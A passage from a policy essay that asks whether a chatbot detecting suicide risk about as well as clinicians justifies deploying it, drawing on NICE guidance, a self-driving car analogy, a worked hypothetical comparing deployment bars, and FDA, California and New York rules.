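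A developer can reduce the confusion by making a narrow claim, such as "In typed role plays, our chatbot recognized suicidal intent about as often as 30 licensed counselors did." The FDA committee wanted labels that describe a device's purpose and limits. But Tom Maddox, one of its members, argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This makes public understanding the weakest of the three premises. But another measure, such as "86% sensitivity", would probably mean even less to most users than a comparison with clinicians.

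### Is detection the right thing to judge?

A system that detects risk as well as clinicians do may not protect users as well as they do, though all three premises depend on its doing so. In DistressBench, models often recognized a crisis but left out a step that would have helped the user get care. Matching clinicians at detection is not enough to justify deploying a chatbot, because its response matters at least as much.

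In England, NICE advises the health service on treatment. Its 2022 guideline *Self-harm* tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, and not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for that purpose. It also tells them not to use tools or risk categories to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Instead, it tells them to assess what each person needs and how to keep that person safe. NHS England extended this advice to all mental health practitioners, on the grounds that suicidal impulses can change within minutes.

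Part of the problem is that suicide is rare, so most predictions of it are false alarms. Suicidal thoughts are also a poor predictor of suicide. Carter and Spittal report that in psychiatric populations, about 1.4% of people with such thoughts die by suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of people without them.

On this view, matching clinicians at prediction is no reason to use a tool. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarizes a study in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. It concluded that services should not use the scales to decide how to manage patients after self-harm, and made no exception for scales that did as well as clinicians.

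Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE went further than its evidence allowed. NICE's review included only two studies, both comparing the predictions of different professions. Neither tested whether using a tool changed patient outcomes. The guideline committee relied mainly on its own experience, and feared that services would use low scores to deny people care. But clinicians without tools also turn people away, and nobody has shown which approach does so more often. Fazel helped develop some of the tools in question, so he has a stake in the dispute.

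Even so, Seyedsalehi and Fazel oppose using prediction tools before researchers have tested them on new patients and measured their effect on decisions and outcomes. They and NICE therefore agree that accuracy alone can't justify using a tool, which is the point that matters most for parity with clinicians.

Neither side of this dispute objects much to a chatbot that notices what a user has written. NHS England tells practitioners to ask openly about suicidal thoughts, to explore what phrases such as "there's not much point any longer" mean, and not to take a denial at face value. A good chatbot would do much the same with the message about the tablets. But the guidance gives reason to object to a chatbot that sorts users into risk levels and offers support only to those at the highest level, even if it sorts them exactly as clinicians would.

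### The comparison with automated cars

Researchers have debated how much safer than human drivers automated cars must be before they go on sale. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios modeled, in some cases hundreds of thousands. The same reasoning would favor releasing a risk detector as soon as it improves on what users have now.

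The public tends to demand more than parity with humans. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, concluded from a survey that people would want automated cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that this is partly because most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Patients may reason similarly if they compare a chatbot with a therapist they know and trust rather than with the average clinician in a study.

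The analogy with self-driving cars fails in ways that mostly weaken the case for early release. Crashes are hard to overlook, so regulators can count them per mile and compare the rate with human drivers'. A chatbot company knows whom its system flagged but not whom it missed, even after a million conversations. Undiscovered misses can't be used to improve the detector, whereas cars can improve with experience on the road. A flag also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, while a safer car prevents crashes by itself.

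Another difference between chatbots and automated cars favors early release. An automated car usually replaces a human driver, but a chatbot often talks with people whose risk no one else is assessing, so even a mediocre detector may be better than none.

The car industry's six-level scale of automation may be a more useful idea to borrow. Trister proposed a similar scale for AI in health care, and FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee saw agreement on such a taxonomy as an important first step. Regulators could then set a higher standard for a chatbot that acts alone than for software that alerts a clinician.

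### One system under several deployment bars

In a hypothetical test, a system and a group of clinicians assess the same 1,000 at-risk users, of whom 800 state their suicidal thoughts plainly and 200 only hint at them.

| | Plain statements caught (of 800) | Hints caught (of 200) | All caught (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 720 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 860 (86%) |
| System | 784 (98%) | 76 (38%) | 860 (86%) |

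Both also wrongly flag 3% of users who are not at risk. If the test is large enough for its margin, the system passes on average.

An absolute floor limits the share of at-risk users a system may miss, regardless of how well clinicians do. With a limit of 20%, the system passes because it misses 14% overall. If the same limit applies to each kind of disclosure, the system fails because it misses 62% of the hints. The clinicians would also fail, because they miss 30% of the hints. A weak group of clinicians can't lower an absolute floor, but somebody has to choose the number, and a strict one may be impossible for both people and software to meet.

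Whether the system leads to better outcomes than the user's real alternative depends heavily on what happens after a flag. Suppose that without the chatbot, friends would notice 250 of the 1,000 users and get effective help for 100. Suppose also that the system detects 86% of the people whom friends didn't help, and that its flags lead to effective help for one in ten of the at-risk users it detects. It would then help about 77 more people, and would do more harm than good only if it stopped more than about 85% of those 250 users from confiding in a friend. If its flags led to effective help for only one in 50 of the at-risk users it detects, that threshold would fall to about 16%.

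The requirement that a clinician with AI do better than a clinician alone applies only where a clinician is involved. If a clinician read every conversation and a flag from either the clinician or the system counted, together they would catch about 961 of the 1,000, assuming their misses were unrelated within each kind of disclosure. False alarms would nearly double, to 5.9% of safe users. But if the clinician came to trust the system and read only what it flagged, they would together catch at most 860, and 64 fewer hints than the clinician would alone. Researchers would need a trial to find out how clinicians behave.

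A rule that no subgroup may be worse off than with clinicians would block this system's deployment. The system does worse for people who hint, which could put whole communities at a disadvantage. Suppose one group makes up a quarter of the at-risk users and its members hint half the time, while everyone else hints a tenth of the time. The system would catch 68% of the first group and clinicians 80%. For everyone else, the system would catch 92% and clinicians 88%. But if nobody in either group would have seen a clinician, both might still be better off with the system than without it. The rule therefore has to specify what "worse off" is measured against. It also has to name the subgroups in advance, because a developer that tests enough of them will find some where the system falls short by chance.

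Under a staged release, the system would start with a small share of users and expand only if monitoring found no serious problem. Clinicians who read only flagged conversations would never discover the hints the system missed. If 1% of conversations involved someone at risk, clinicians who read a random 10,000 would find about 12 hints and one or two plain statements that the system had missed, enough to suggest a pattern. If 0.15% did, they would find about two missed hints, which could easily be due to chance.

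| Deployment bar | Verdict on the system | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Matches clinicians on average | Pass | Hints being no more common in real use than in the test |
| Misses at most 20% overall | Pass | The same |
| Misses at most 20% of each kind of disclosure | Fail | The limit, which clinicians also exceed |
| Better outcomes than the user's real alternative | Probably pass | Whether flags lead to help, and whether users still confide in others |
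| Clinician with AI beats clinician alone | Unknown without a trial | Whether clinicians keep looking for what the system misses |
| No subgroup worse off than with clinicians | Fail | Which subgroups the test covers |
| Staged release with monitoring | Pass for the first stage | Whether clinicians read unflagged conversations |

The right condition depends on the decision the developer faces. If people already use the chatbot and it has no detector, the sensible comparison is with what those users would otherwise have, and a staged release would be reasonable. If the company plans to replace trained staff who now read the conversations, matching clinicians on average is too weak a condition. With this system in place of the staff, the chance of noticing a user who hints at risk would fall from 70% to 38%, and the company could still truthfully say that its software matched clinicians.

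### What regulators and lawmakers require

The FDA's advisory committee discussed medical devices that diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. Its chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, so the committee's advice doesn't directly cover products like ChatGPT. At the time, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health.

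The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. It wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, false-negative rates for safety events, and an evaluation that began under clinicians' supervision. For an over-the-counter version that would diagnose people on its own, the committee asked for "high diagnostic concordance with clinicians", extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or escalate care when the risk was high. According to the FDA's summary, trials may also need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement.

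These requests come close to a parity requirement, but neither document gives a detection rate or a margin. Concordance also differs from parity because it rewards a system for missing the same cases clinicians miss. The committee is advisory, so its views don't bind the FDA.

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), applies to consumer products. An operator must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The operator must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law doesn't define. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes the 2025 law as requiring protocols to detect suicidal ideation, but the law mentions detection only in its list of what operators must report to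 the state each year from July 2027. It sets no detection rate and makes no comparison with clinicians.

The yearly reports won't fill that gap. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but that number would be the same whether the system had caught 860 of 1,000 at-risk users or 860 of 5,000. An earlier version of the bill required regular independent audits and a count of the interactions in which the system detected suicidal ideation, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law requires neither. That count would also have left out the cases the system missed, although an auditor might have looked for them.

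Looking for misses intrudes on users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that, to comply with the California law, operators may have to analyze conversations and keep sensitive mental health information, which could conflict with their privacy obligations.

*Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a section of New York's business law, makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. Mitrani reports in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the law took effect on November 5, 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The section doesn't set a detection rate or mention clinicians. A court deciding whether an operator's efforts were reasonable might consider how well clinicians detect suicidal ideation, but the section doesn't require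 it to.

California added stronger protections for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, a law named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could be liable if they fail to act. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

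The duty to alert parents makes the choice of alarm threshold more important, because a missed hint produces no alert and a false alarm tells a parent that their child may be suicidal. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, writes that operators will also have to assess risks before new releases. The version of the bill that the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2026) analyzed in the spring required operators to submit audits and the state's attorney general to report on them each year. To judge whether a chatbot detects risk well enough, an auditor needs a baseline, and clinicians' results on both plain statements and hints would be a reasonable one to start with.

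A 2026 New York bill, S. 9051-B, could make detection harder. It would restrict companion features for minors and for users whose age the operator hasn't established. The bill sets no detection rate and would leave the existing duty to detect suicidal ideation in place, but it would bar chatbots from asking unsolicited questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. It would also bar them from using mental health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before, with no exception for suicide risk. If a teenager mentioned saving up tablets on Tuesday and wrote a vague goodbye on Friday, a clinician with notes from Tuesday would use the first message to interpret the second, but the chatbot would not be allowed to.
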